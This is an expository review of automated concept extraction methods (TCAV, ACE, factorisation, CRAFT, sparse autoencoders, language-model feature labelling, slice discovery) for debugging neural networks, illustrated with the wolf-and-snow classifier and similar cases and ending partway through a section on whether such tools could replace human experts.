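# Automated Concept Extraction in Model Debugging by Human Experts

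## What it takes to debug a neural network

Model debugging means finding, explaining and repairing the cause of a trained machine-learning model's unwanted behaviour. The experts who do this know enough about machine learning, or about the model's subject matter, to judge whether an explanation of the model's behaviour is right. Automated concept extraction is a family of techniques for helping them. An algorithm searches a neural network's internal activity for recurring patterns, and an expert looks through the patterns for the one causing the fault.

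### Why the code does not show the fault

A neural network is a calculation that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "wolf". The calculation runs in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by other numbers (the weights), adds up the results and passes on a new list. The list a layer computes for a given input is the layer's activation.

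*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) splits a network's computation into two parts at a chosen layer. If the layer has *m* neurons, each computing one number, its activation *a*(*x*) for an input *x* is a list of *m* numbers. The network's output is *f*(*x*) = *g*(*a*(*x*)), where *g* is the computation after that layer. If the output depends on snow in the photograph, *a*(*x*) must therefore contain some information about the snow.

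Training adjusts a neural network's weights until its outputs match the labels people gave a set of examples. The code specifies only the arithmetic, so the same code can produce a good or bad wolf classifier depending on the photographs. Reading the code can reveal the cause of a crash or a misshapen data table, but not that the network relies on the wrong thing. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, describe such systems as failing silently, making wrong decisions without error messages. A symptom is also less closely tied to a particular fix than in ordinary programming, where, according to *Who's the Leader?* (2025), a problem tends to have one matching solution. Adebayo and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sort the possible causes into faults in the data, faults in the model and contamination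 of the inputs at test time.

### A classifier that recognises wolves by snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues give the standard teaching example. They picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on the activations these photographs produced in an early layer of Inception, Google's image network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

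Snow and wolves form a spurious correlation here, a link that holds in the training data but not in the world. The example is also a planted defect, a fault that researchers train into a model on purpose so that they can grade an investigator's answer. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposes a collection of models with planted defects. These defects tend to be cleaner than natural ones, but natural ones do occur. Pahde and colleagues describe skin-cancer models that associate sticking plasters with harmless moles because the plasters appear mostly beside harmless moles in the training images.

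### From a failure to a checked repair

Somebody first has to notice that something is wrong. The wolf classifier's fault shows when it labels a husky on snow "wolf". If the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, they may include no such husky, and the accuracy will look excellent. Ribeiro and colleagues had a text classifier with this problem. It separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94.0% accuracy, but web pages on the same subjects with only 57.3%. A cleaned-up version scored lower on the posts (88.6%) and higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone who went by test accuracy would have chosen the worse model.

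At this point the expert contributes a sense of where people will use the model and how that differs from the test. Experience does not guarantee this sense. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, asked 18 practitioners how they would examine a room classifier intended for blind users but trained on glossy pictures from the web. Of those with moderate or long experience in computer vision, 75% discussed looking for hidden failures only when the interviewers prompted them. Teams are also slow to notice failures in live systems. Leest and colleagues point out that teams often lack timely correct answers to compare with the model's, and have to match error flags by hand, contact other teams and consult people who know the subject.

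The next step is to form a hypothesis, a testable statement of where or why the model goes wrong. The model might have labelled the husky a "wolf" because of the snow, the dog's colouring or pose, or the poor quality of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's answers, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Twelve students mentioned snow as a possible cue and ten trusted the model. After the students saw the same photographs with explanations marking the parts that counted most towards each answer, 25 mentioned snow and three trusted the model. Part of the gain may have come from a second look, since no comparison group looked twice without explanations.

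The hypothesis is that the model uses snow and should not. The training data cannot establish the second part, because a rule about snow and a rule about animals fit the 20 photographs equally well. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) states the general result, which goes back to earlier work: two causal accounts can agree on all the training data and still disagree about which feature will stay reliable elsewhere. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge. Any adult has that knowledge about wolves, but judging skin moles takes a dermatologist. Pahde and colleagues warn that unusual behaviour in a medical model may be clinically valid but rare.

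The next step is to test the hypothesis. One could paste the husky onto grass and the wolf onto snowless rock, and see whether the model's answer depends on the background or the animal. This takes little computing time but is fiddly, because the two pictures should differ in only one respect. Just three of the 18 practitioners in the 2023 interviews tested their hypotheses this way. Most made a correction and checked whether the model improved, which can take a training run for every guess.

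Repairing a network can mean adding photographs of huskies in snow and wolves on grass and training it again. Pahde and colleagues review methods that take less work, which train the network a little further with a penalty for using the unwanted cue, or alter its activations while it runs. All of these methods require someone to mark which images contain the cue, and some require its exact position. The effort this takes depends on who can do the marking. When the cues were single words, Ribeiro and colleagues could give the job to crowd workers with no knowledge of machine learning, who struck out words that seemed irrelevant to religion. After three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each, the classifier did much better on the web pages.

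Finally, the expert has to check that the repair did not break anything else. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found on two image benchmarks that correcting a model's reliance on one shortcut made it rely more on others. Alavi uses a simplified linear model to show how a repair can do harm. Each cue adds to a total if it points to the right answer and subtracts from it if it points to the wrong one, and the model answers correctly when the total is above zero.

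In an example with invented numbers, a model recognizes wolves by the animal's shape, with strength 2, by snow, with strength 1.5, and by a bare neck, with strength 2.5, because no wolf in the training set wore a collar. A wolf in snow with a researcher's radio collar scores 2 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1, and the model classifies it correctly. Removing the reliance on snow lowers the score to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, which makes the answer wrong, because the snow had happened to offset the collar. The worst case, a collared wolf on grass, improves from −2 to −0.5 but is still misclassified. Alavi proves that in this model the accuracy on the worst-served group never falls as repairs cover more shortcuts, although accuracy on particular groups can fall. Tests with deep networks showed the same pattern.

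An expert who retests only for reliance on snow will not notice if the model has switched to the collar. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the usual evaluation also shows only that the model avoids a known shortcut, not whether it now uses sensible features.

### Eighteen people and a faulty bird classifier

Much of the case for giving experts better explanations depends on whether they can use them. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) watched 18 machine-learning practitioners each spend an hour trying to use explanations to debug a model that sorted bird photographs into ten species. The researchers had planted several defects in the model. Cacti appeared in all the training pictures of gila woodpeckers and in no others, so the model learned to associate cacti with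 that species. It had also learned to recognize pine grosbeaks from the red males and failed on the yellow females.

The participants had heat maps of the pixels that influenced each answer. They also had statistics in words, such as how often the model used "cactus" and how often it was right when it did, and a page on what a bird expert would look for. On average, they found 3.5 bugs and a suitable correction for each, and the most successful participant found seven. Some with little computer vision experience found one or none and did not know where to begin. Three experienced participants also found fewer than two, because they did not want to work through the model's features or were looking for a different kind of bug.

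These results show that people can debug with such material, but not how much work it saves, because nobody attempted the same task without it. Some of the labour had also moved to crowd workers, who described the highlighted parts of the images to provide the word statistics.

Participants focused on errors they could see in the table of results and forgot that the model might rely on a bad cue even for a class with high accuracy. One decided after a few images that the model had a general colour bias, then found confirmation in picture after picture. Only two asked how the software computed the heat maps. All but one used knowledge about birds, but not consistently. Two applied it to tell similar woodpeckers apart, but did not look up the grosbeak and missed the difference between the sexes.

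Several participants wanted the tool to compare the model's cues with expert knowledge automatically and list the suspicious ones. Balayn and colleagues argue against automating this step. They note that people can disagree about whether a cactus is a fair clue to a desert woodpecker, and that a tool that decided this out of the user's view would be another black box. Four academic researchers interviewed for a later study, *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025), had similar doubts. They complained that their tools flagged problems without explaining the causes, and they wanted automatic suggestions but did not believe in fully automatic debugging. This evidence is limited to four people's opinions about the tools of the time.

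### Supplied and extracted concepts

The word statistics in the bird study came from people describing pictures. Concept tools go to the activations instead. A concept, in this field, is a pattern in activations that is supposed to stand for something a person can name, such as "snow". In the simplest case the pattern is a direction, a list *h* of *m* numbers to set against the *m* numbers of the activation. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives a score,

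*s*(*x*) = *h*₁*a*₁(*x*) + … + *h*ₘ*a*ₘ(*x*),

which should be high for photographs with snow and low for the rest.

A supplied concept is one that people chose in advance and defined with examples or words. Someone who suspects that a model relies on snow, for example, collects pictures with and without snow and fits a simple classifier to distinguish the model's activations on the two sets. The classifier's weights serve as *h*. Supplied concepts can be very useful, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a model of knee arthritis that improved markedly when medical experts intervened through them. It adds that concepts curated for one task do not carry over easily to another. The method also cannot test for a concept that nobody thinks to supply.

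An extracted concept is one that an algorithm finds in a network's activations without being told what to look for. Several kinds of algorithm do this. Each takes the network's activations for many photographs and returns a set of directions. A person or a language model then looks at the photographs that score highest on each direction and writes a label for it.

An extracted snow concept could help at every step of debugging the wolf classifier. An expert might see that the concept weighs heavily in favour of "wolf" before the model has misclassified any husky, which would give them a hypothesis to test. Suppressing the concept and observing how the predictions change would test it without a new training run. Ranking the photographs by their concept score would identify the snowy ones for the repair, and the final check would include measuring how sensitive the model still is to the concept.

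Pahde and colleagues tried much of this sequence on medical models, building on the cycle of finding, correcting and re-evaluating faults that *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) proposed. When they ranked images by a concept score, they found images with rulers and pacemakers that the existing annotations had missed. That score came from a supplied concept, however, and finding unknown faults was less dependable. Their search for internal units that behaved unlike the rest exposed a reliance on rulers in skin images, but an artificial brightness change in chest X-rays was hard to recognise among the units. A very dominant cue, such as snow behind every wolf, may not stand out as unusual at all.

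An expert still has to inspect the extracted directions to find the one that represents the fault, and Pahde and colleagues stress that there may not be one. Suppressing a concept can also cause what they call "collateral damage" to valid concepts entangled with it, as might happen if snow and white fur shared a direction.

With automated concept extraction, experts sift and judge candidate concepts instead of collecting examples of a cue they suspect, and it is not obvious which takes more work. Can these tools reduce the expert work in debugging? Can poor concepts make debugging harder by leading an expert to pursue the wrong cause or miss the right one? And should the tools assist experts or replace them?

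## How concepts are extracted automatically

Concept extraction usually involves finding directions in a network's activations and estimating how much each direction matters to the output, according to *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023). The best-known early method automates only the estimation, so a person has to supply the concept.

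### TCAV: a person supplies the concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. As for any supplied concept, an analyst who suspects that the wolf classifier relies on snow fits a linear classifier to separate one layer's activations on snow pictures from its activations on random pictures. The linear classifier's weights give the snow direction *h*, called the concept activation vector. In some of the experiments, about 30 snow pictures from a search engine were enough.

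The score that *h* gives an activation shows how much snow it contains, but not whether the network uses the snow. For that, TCAV measures what happens to the output for "wolf" when the activation moves slightly in the snow direction. If *g* is the part of the network after the chosen layer, up to its raw score for "wolf" (the logit), the sensitivity for a photograph *x* is

*S*(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [*g*(*a*(*x*) + ε*h*) − *g*(*a*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*g*(*a*(*x*)) · *h*.

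This is the slope of the output along *h*. A positive value means that slightly more snow in the activation would make the network lean further towards "wolf". The TCAV score for the whole class is the fraction of its photographs with a positive slope:

TCAV = (wolf photographs with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (all wolf photographs).

If 45 of 50 wolf photographs have a positive slope, the score is 0.9. The size of the slopes doesn't affect the score, so a concept with small positive slopes for every photograph scores as high as one with large positive slopes.

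Any two sets of pictures will produce a direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the linear classifier many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and drop the concept unless a statistical test shows that its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This guards against chance but not against badly chosen examples. If all the snow pictures are also bright, the direction may represent brightness. Directions do pick up such associations. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction learned from pictures of CEOs, pinstripes ranked highest.

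### ACE: image segments replace the examples

To use TCAV, a person must first think of a concept to test, such as snow. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) removed that requirement with an algorithm called ACE, which takes its examples from the training images.

ACE starts with 50 images of one class. Segmentation software cuts each image into 15 pieces, then separately into 50 and 80, because textures, object parts and whole objects come in different sizes. That makes 145 pieces per image and 7,250 for the class. ACE enlarges each piece to the size the network expects, fills the gaps with grey, and records the network's activation for it at one layer. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers of Inception-V3 and chose a late one, because early layers are better at matching colours and textures and late ones at matching objects.

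An algorithm called *k*-means then sorts the pieces into 25 clusters. It places 25 centres among the activations, assigns each piece to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pieces, and repeats until little changes. In effect it looks for centres that make

Σᵢ ‖*a*ᵢ − (nearest centre)‖²

as small as possible, where *a*ᵢ is the activation of piece *i*. ACE keeps the 40 pieces closest to each centre and discards clusters that are too small or come from too few images. Each surviving cluster takes the place of the analyst's examples in TCAV, which gives it an importance score.

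For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they examined. The method is appealing for debugging because nobody had to suspect jerseys in advance. A person still had to recognise that the cluster showed jerseys and decide whether it was a fault for the model to rely on them.

The concepts ACE extracts are not always easy to recognise. When 30 participants described each concept in one word, on average a little over half gave the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". An expert would test those two readings differently. ACE can also return near-duplicates, as when it produced separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea.

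The rule for discarding clusters is meant to remove concepts that are uninformative about the class in general, such as Ghorbani and colleagues' example of grass that appears in a single picture of a police van. But a fault may also come from a handful of images, such as a few skin photographs with a ruler in them, and the rule could discard the evidence of it. The other settings are also open to choice. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses an earlier layer and ten clusters by default.

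### Matrix factorisation: activations as mixtures

With *k*-means, every piece belongs to exactly one cluster, although a piece of a wolf photograph may contain both snow and fur. Matrix factorisation allows mixtures. It stacks the activations of *n* inputs into a table *A* with *n* rows and *m* columns and looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

*A* ≈ *UV*.

Each of the *r* rows of *V* is a concept direction of *m* numbers. Each row of *U* gives the amount of each concept in one input. The algorithm chooses *U* and *V* to minimise ‖*A* − *UV*‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of *A* and *UV*. In the most common version, neither *U* nor *V* may contain negative numbers.

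In an invented layer with three neurons, suppose snow has the direction (4, 0, 1) and fur has (0, 3, 1). A patch with activation (8, 3, 3) is two parts snow and one part fur, since 2 × (4, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 3, 1) = (8, 3, 3), and its row in *U* is (2, 1). Clustering would have to assign the patch to just one of them. Because the method doesn't allow negative numbers, concepts can only be added, so no patch is ever described as "snow minus fur", which would be hard to picture.

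*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) shows that most extraction methods solve this problem under different constraints. For example, ACE's clustering requires each row of *U* to contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) applied factorisation to image networks. A layer in such a network produces a grid of activations, one for each region of the image. The paper's method (ICE) uses every position in the grid as a row of *A*, so it needs no segmentation. Because *UV* has the same form as *A*, one can also feed it into the rest of the network and count how often the prediction changes, a check that ACE did not permit. Zhang and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 concepts per class. Using more concepts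 generally reproduced the predictions better, but it also gave people more concepts to examine.

CRAFT (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) has some features that suit debugging particularly well. To explain the class "wolf", it gathers the images that the network classified as wolves, rightly or wrongly, because using only correct classifications would hide the network's errors. It then factorises the activations of crops from these images to find concepts. If a concept looks muddled, CRAFT can split it by taking the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorising their activations at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have combined the concept's parts. It estimates each concept's importance with Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output comes from varying the amount of that concept.

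Fel and colleagues describe a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a standard network labelled "shovel". A heat map showed which parts of the picture influenced the network, but not what it had detected there. The two most influential concepts that CRAFT extracted were dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and what they call "ski pants", which people wear to shovel snow. This is a reasonable hypothesis about the error, but it depends on a person having looked at the crops and interpreted them as ski pants.

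Crops and grid squares cut across objects, which can make concepts hard to recognise. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) returned to segments, but used the Segment Anything Model, a modern segmentation network that follows the outlines of objects. The paper's method, HU-MCD, carries the mask through the network's layers and ignores values that come only from the masked area. This avoids painting the surroundings grey, which can itself affect the activations. HU-MCD then clusters the segments, setting the number of clusters to the average number of segments per image. Earlier methods used a fixed number, such as 10 or 25.

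A concept in HU-MCD is a small group of directions, since "wheel" may vary in more than one way. The method splits the activation at the network's last hidden layer into a part for each concept and a remainder that no concept covers:

*a* = *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ᵣ + *a*_rest.

The logit is a weighted sum of this layer's activations, so if *w* is the list of weights for a class, *w* · *a* is exactly the sum of *w* · *a*₁, *w* · *a*₂ and so on, including the remainder. The expert can therefore see how much of the decision the concepts leave unexplained. In an example from Grobrügge and colleagues, the concepts account for 0.66 of the total. Examining the concepts more closely will not reveal a fault that lies in the other third.

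### Sparse autoencoders

The factorisation methods typically extract a few dozen concepts for one class at a time, but language models need many more. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) states that a language model represents more features than it has directions, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to separate them. It reconstructs each activation from a few active units out of a very large number.

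An SAE has two halves. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their starting point, the encoder turns an activation *a* into a longer list *z*, and the decoder turns *z* back into an approximation *â*:

*z* = ReLU(*E*(*a* − *b*) + *c*),

*â* = *Dz* + *b*.

*E* and *D* are tables of weights, *b* and *c* are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *z* shows how strongly one unit, or feature, is active. Each feature also has a column in *D*, the direction it adds to the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts the weights and constants to reduce

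loss = ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σⱼ *z*ⱼ.

The first term penalises inaccurate copies and the sum penalises activity, so the SAE learns to use few active features. A person sets λ, which determines how much the sum counts relative to the first term. If λ is too low, many features are active at once and each means little on its own. If it is too high, the copy loses information.

The penalty also shrinks all the values in *z*, including the ones that should be large. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced it with a rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the copying error, and a person chooses *k* directly.

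In *A* ≈ *UV*, *z* is a row of *U* and the decoder directions are the rows of *V*. The main differences are the number of concepts and the encoder, which computes the concepts in a new input in one step.

Someone also has to choose the layer and the number of features. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through the network, where they expected to find many concepts not yet specialised for predicting the next word. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In their experiments, up to 90% of features stopped activating when they took no countermeasures, but only 7% did in the largest SAE, where they used them. Researchers have no agreed way to pick the right size, and Rocchi and colleagues note that small changes in these settings can produce very different concepts with a similar copying error.

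### A news classifier taken apart

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) applies an SAE to a language model that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The extraction steps are easier to follow on a model of this size.

The classifier splits an article into tokens and, at the chosen layer, computes an activation of 768 numbers for each token. The SAE has 6,144 hidden units, eight times as many, so its encoder table *E* contains 6,144 × 768, or about 4.7 million, weights. For each token, the encoder computes 6,144 values, keeps the eight largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each of the eight features' directions by its value and adds the results to get 768 numbers. Training on many tokens brings these numbers closer to the original activation, without using subject labels such as "sport"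 or "business".

After training, Kerrigan and colleagues ran the articles through again and recorded which tokens activated each feature. One feature was active on sports statistics and another on the first number in a match score. Others were active on mentions of two Nintendo games consoles or in discussions of hostages.

The passages that activate a feature most strongly usually have a clear theme, and those that activate it less strongly have a vaguer one. One feature's strongest examples were all about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones concerned international conflict more broadly. Another was most active on the Space Shuttle but also, less strongly, on the word "shuttled" in a sentence unrelated to space. An expert who reads only the top examples will think such a feature is more specific than it is.

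Reading about 6,000 features is impractical, so the tool ranks them by the classifier's errors. Suppose the expert wants to know why it files Sci/Tech articles under Business. For each feature, the tool takes all the articles in which at least one token activates it and computes

share = (those that are Sci/Tech but predicted Business) / (all articles that activate the feature).

If a feature is active in 200 articles and 30 of them contain this error, its share is 15%. The features with the largest shares go to the top of the list.

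This narrows the search considerably, but Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. A faint activation counts as much as a strong one, and the ranking shows only a correlation. A feature for "software company earnings" might top the list because such articles are hard to classify, even if the feature doesn't cause any mistakes. To check whether it does, the expert can set the feature's value to zero, rebuild the activation and see whether the prediction changes. Liu and Deng use this kind of intervention to test what features do.

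Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, make the link between concepts and predictions exact by building the SAE into an image classifier. The later layers receive only the rebuilt activation, so everything they use has passed through the concepts. The classifier also consists of special layers, called B-cos layers, whose combined effect on any given input is a plain multiplication by a table of weights that depends on that input. As a result,

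logit for a class = Σₖ (contribution of concept *k*),

and the strength of each concept is in turn a sum of contributions from individual pixels. In one picture of a school bus, a concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". All the classes share one set of concepts, which helps when an expert wants to know why the network confused two of them. The drawback for debugging is that the network has to have this design. An expert with a faulty ordinary classifier would have to build a new one, and the new one might not have the same fault.

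### Labels written by language models

A patient person could perhaps label 6,144 features by hand, but not 16 million. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* described using GPT-4 to write and score explanations for every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2. Researchers now use the same approach for SAE features.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline for labeling SAE features. The software runs a large body of text, 10 million tokens in the paper, through the model and the SAE, and records where each feature is active. For each feature, it picks 40 passages of 32 tokens and marks which tokens are active and how strongly. A language model then reads the passages and writes a short description of what they have in common. For a feature active in "will return to",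 "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", it described words of movement or change, often indicating a return or reversal. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $200 for a million features.

The label depends on which passages the model reads. If it reads only the strongest examples, it tends to write a concise label that fits those examples and misses the rest. If it reads examples from the whole range of strengths, the label may become too broad to be meaningful. A feature that is never active in the text can't be labeled at all. In one large SAE, 15% of the features were not active anywhere in the 10 million tokens, and a feature for a rare fault could easily be among them.

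A label is a guess, and the usual way to test it is to see whether it predicts the feature's activity in other text. In simulation scoring, a second language model reads only the label and a new passage, and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. If *z*ₜ is the real activity on token *t* and *p*ₜ the prediction, the score is their correlation,

*r* = Σₜ (*z*ₜ − *z̄*)(*p*ₜ − *p̄*) / √[Σₜ (*z*ₜ − *z̄*)² · Σₜ (*p*ₜ − *p̄*)²],

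where the bars denote averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real values, and 0 means no linear relation.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use a simpler test called detection. The second model receives the label and a mixture of passages, and predicts whether the feature is active in each one. A common measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive passages. If the model correctly classifies 45 of 50 active passages and 40 of 50 inactive ones, the balanced accuracy is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85.

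*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests labels carefully. It uses separate articles for writing and testing the labels, and two language models test each other's labels on up to 50 active and 50 inactive passages per feature. It also includes harder passages, in which a similar feature is active but the one under test is not. By contrast, *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, tests each label on 14 passages, ten of them picked at random. *From Input to Output* (2026) instead has a language model write new passages that fit the label and near misses that do not, then measures the feature on both.

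The near misses matter because a label can be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a neuron that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores highly because it covers every active case and random text rarely contains the word in other contexts, where the label would be wrong. An expert who relied on the label would look for the wrong trigger.

Some tests are also flawed in how they are built. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing, a test in which certain tokens are marked and a language model judges whether they fit the label. In stored results for GPT-2 on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, inactive passages had more marks on average than active ones (3.6 against 1.9). A rule that was given the number of marks on inactive passages and only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy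 of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models given the labels. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the label is good, although Chen did not find that the models exploited the marks or that published rankings of features were wrong. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes leaving labels out and testing directly whether a feature's examples belong together, for instance by hiding an intruder among them.

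Even an accurate label of this kind describes when a feature is active, not how it affects the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple theme. For debugging, the effect on the output is often more important.

### Slice discovery: clustering the errors

All the methods so far begin with the model's activations and leave the errors for later. Slice discovery begins with the errors. A slice is a group of similar inputs on which the model does badly. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, define "badly" by comparison with the remaining data:

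accuracy inside the slice < accuracy outside it − ε,

where a person sets ε. For the models they trained, they used ten percentage points.

One example is a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so many of the positive X-rays show one, and such models learn to detect drains. They then miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. The slice they miss is "collapsed lung, no drain", and hospital records may not show which X-rays belong to it.

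The Domino method looks for groups of similar inputs on which a model makes mistakes. It first converts every input into a list of numbers with a separate network, trained on images and text together so that pictures and phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. It then clusters the inputs using these lists, the model's predictions and the correct answers, so that a cluster tends to contain inputs that look alike and that the model gets wrong in the same way. Finally, it finds phrases that match each cluster and offers them as a description.

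To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases with known slices, which came from planted spurious correlations, rare kinds of input or wrong labels. Domino identified the slice in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

Slice discovery outputs a rule ψ(*x*, *y*) that takes an input and its correct answer and returns 1 if the pair belongs to the slice and 0 if not. A slice differs from a concept, which is a pattern inside the model that is present to some degree in any input and may be harmless. A slice is by definition a set of inputs on which the model performs poorly, but it does not show what in the model caused the errors. With the wolf classifier, slice discovery might return "huskies on snow" and "wolves on grass", and the expert would have to work out that snow was the common factor. In the X-ray case, the slice consists of images without the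 feature the model relies on.

The two approaches also fail in different circumstances. If the test photographs include no husky on snow, there are no errors to cluster, but an extraction method could still find a snow concept. If the errors instead come from wrong labels in the data, there may be no faulty concept to extract, and the expert would find the problem sooner by looking at a slice.

### What people still decide

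Besides judging the concepts, people choose several technical settings in each method, and an expert using a ready-made tool may not know about these choices.

| Method | Layer | Number of concepts | Data | Naming | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Chosen by the analyst | As many as the analyst thinks of | Examples of each concept (about 30 images) and random images | The analyst, in advance | The analyst decides what to test; a statistical test removes unreliable concepts |
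| ACE | A late layer, after comparing several | 25 clusters, before discards | 50 training images of one class | A person looking at the segments | Rules on cluster size and frequency, then TCAV score |
| ICE | The last layer before the final classification | 5 to 50 tried | Training images of one class | A person looking at the highest-scoring images | Estimated weight in the prediction |
| CRAFT | A late layer, then earlier ones for unclear concepts | Set by the user | Images the model assigned to one class | A person looking at crops | Sobol index; a person decides which concepts to split |
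| HU-MCD | The last hidden layer | Average number of segments per image | Any images the user picks | A person looking at segments | Contribution to the logit |
| SAE on the news classifier | One layer, chosen in advance | 6,144 features, 8 active per token | News articles | A person reading passages, or a language model | Ranking by type of error, then a person's choice |
| FaCT | Chosen when building the network | Set when building the network | Training images of all classes | A person looking at highlighted pixels | Contribution to the logit |
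| Slice discovery (Domino) | None in the faulty model; the user picks a separate network | Number of slices, set by the user | Inputs with correct answers, including some errors | Automatic phrases, which a person checks | Size of the drop in accuracy, then a person's choice |

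## When extracted concepts would save expert work and when they would add to it

Extracted concepts save work only if the hypotheses they suggest save more time than it takes to read and test them. Researchers disagree about how likely that is, and about whether a person should do the reading and testing.

### Proposing a cause and checking it

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) divides the search for a model's systematic faults into two stages, hypothesizing and validating. In its example, a practitioner checking a toxicity classifier notices that it has marked a few harmless comments about Muslims as toxic, and suspects that it misjudges such comments more often than others. A few errors aren't enough to confirm this, because every classifier gets some inputs wrong, whereas in ordinary software one wrong output is a bug. The practitioner therefore has to compare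 error rates over many comments.

To check a hypothesis about how a model handles comments about Muslims, a practitioner first has to find those comments. A search for "muslim" or "islam" misses the ones that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. Yang and colleagues built SemSlicer, a tool that takes a criterion such as "Muslim", has a language model turn it into a yes-or-no question, and applies that question to every comment in the dataset. This makes checking much quicker, but the practitioner still has to come up with the hypothesis.

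Concept extraction helps experts mainly with forming hypotheses. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are best at discovering concepts that an investigator could not have named in advance, even if the concepts themselves are familiar. A researcher may know what surprise is, for example, without knowing that surprise in a headline predicts clicks. When the investigator can already name the concept, Peng and colleagues accept that simpler methods, such as a classifier trained on the original activations, have mostly done better. An SAE's copy of an activation cannot contain more information about the concept than the original.

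They also point out that people can check an SAE's suggestions without using the SAE. Once a concept has a name, people or a language model can label the data for it directly, so it no longer matters if the feature missed some cases. An expert who sees a "snow" concept can sort the wolf photographs by whether they contain snow and compare the error rates of the two groups. Even an unreliable feature can lead to a sound finding this way, if someone does the check.

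### The case for replacing the expert

The argument for taking experts out of debugging starts with their limited time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that explain other models, describes the field's aim as reducing human labour and extending analysis to larger models and more tasks.

The next premise is that models are too large to inspect by hand. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *DECODE* that SAEs usually have 16,384 to 262,144 features, each with dozens of example passages and often several competing labels. At ten minutes a feature, an expert would need about 2,700 hours to inspect the smallest of these, well over a year of full-time work. Earlier studies often inspected about a hundred features.

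People also look only for faults they can imagine. Peng and colleagues describe an SAE analysis of the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. It showed that raters tended to favour toxic responses and to mark down responses that emphasised environmental sustainability. An auditor writing a checklist might have included the first bias, but probably not the second.

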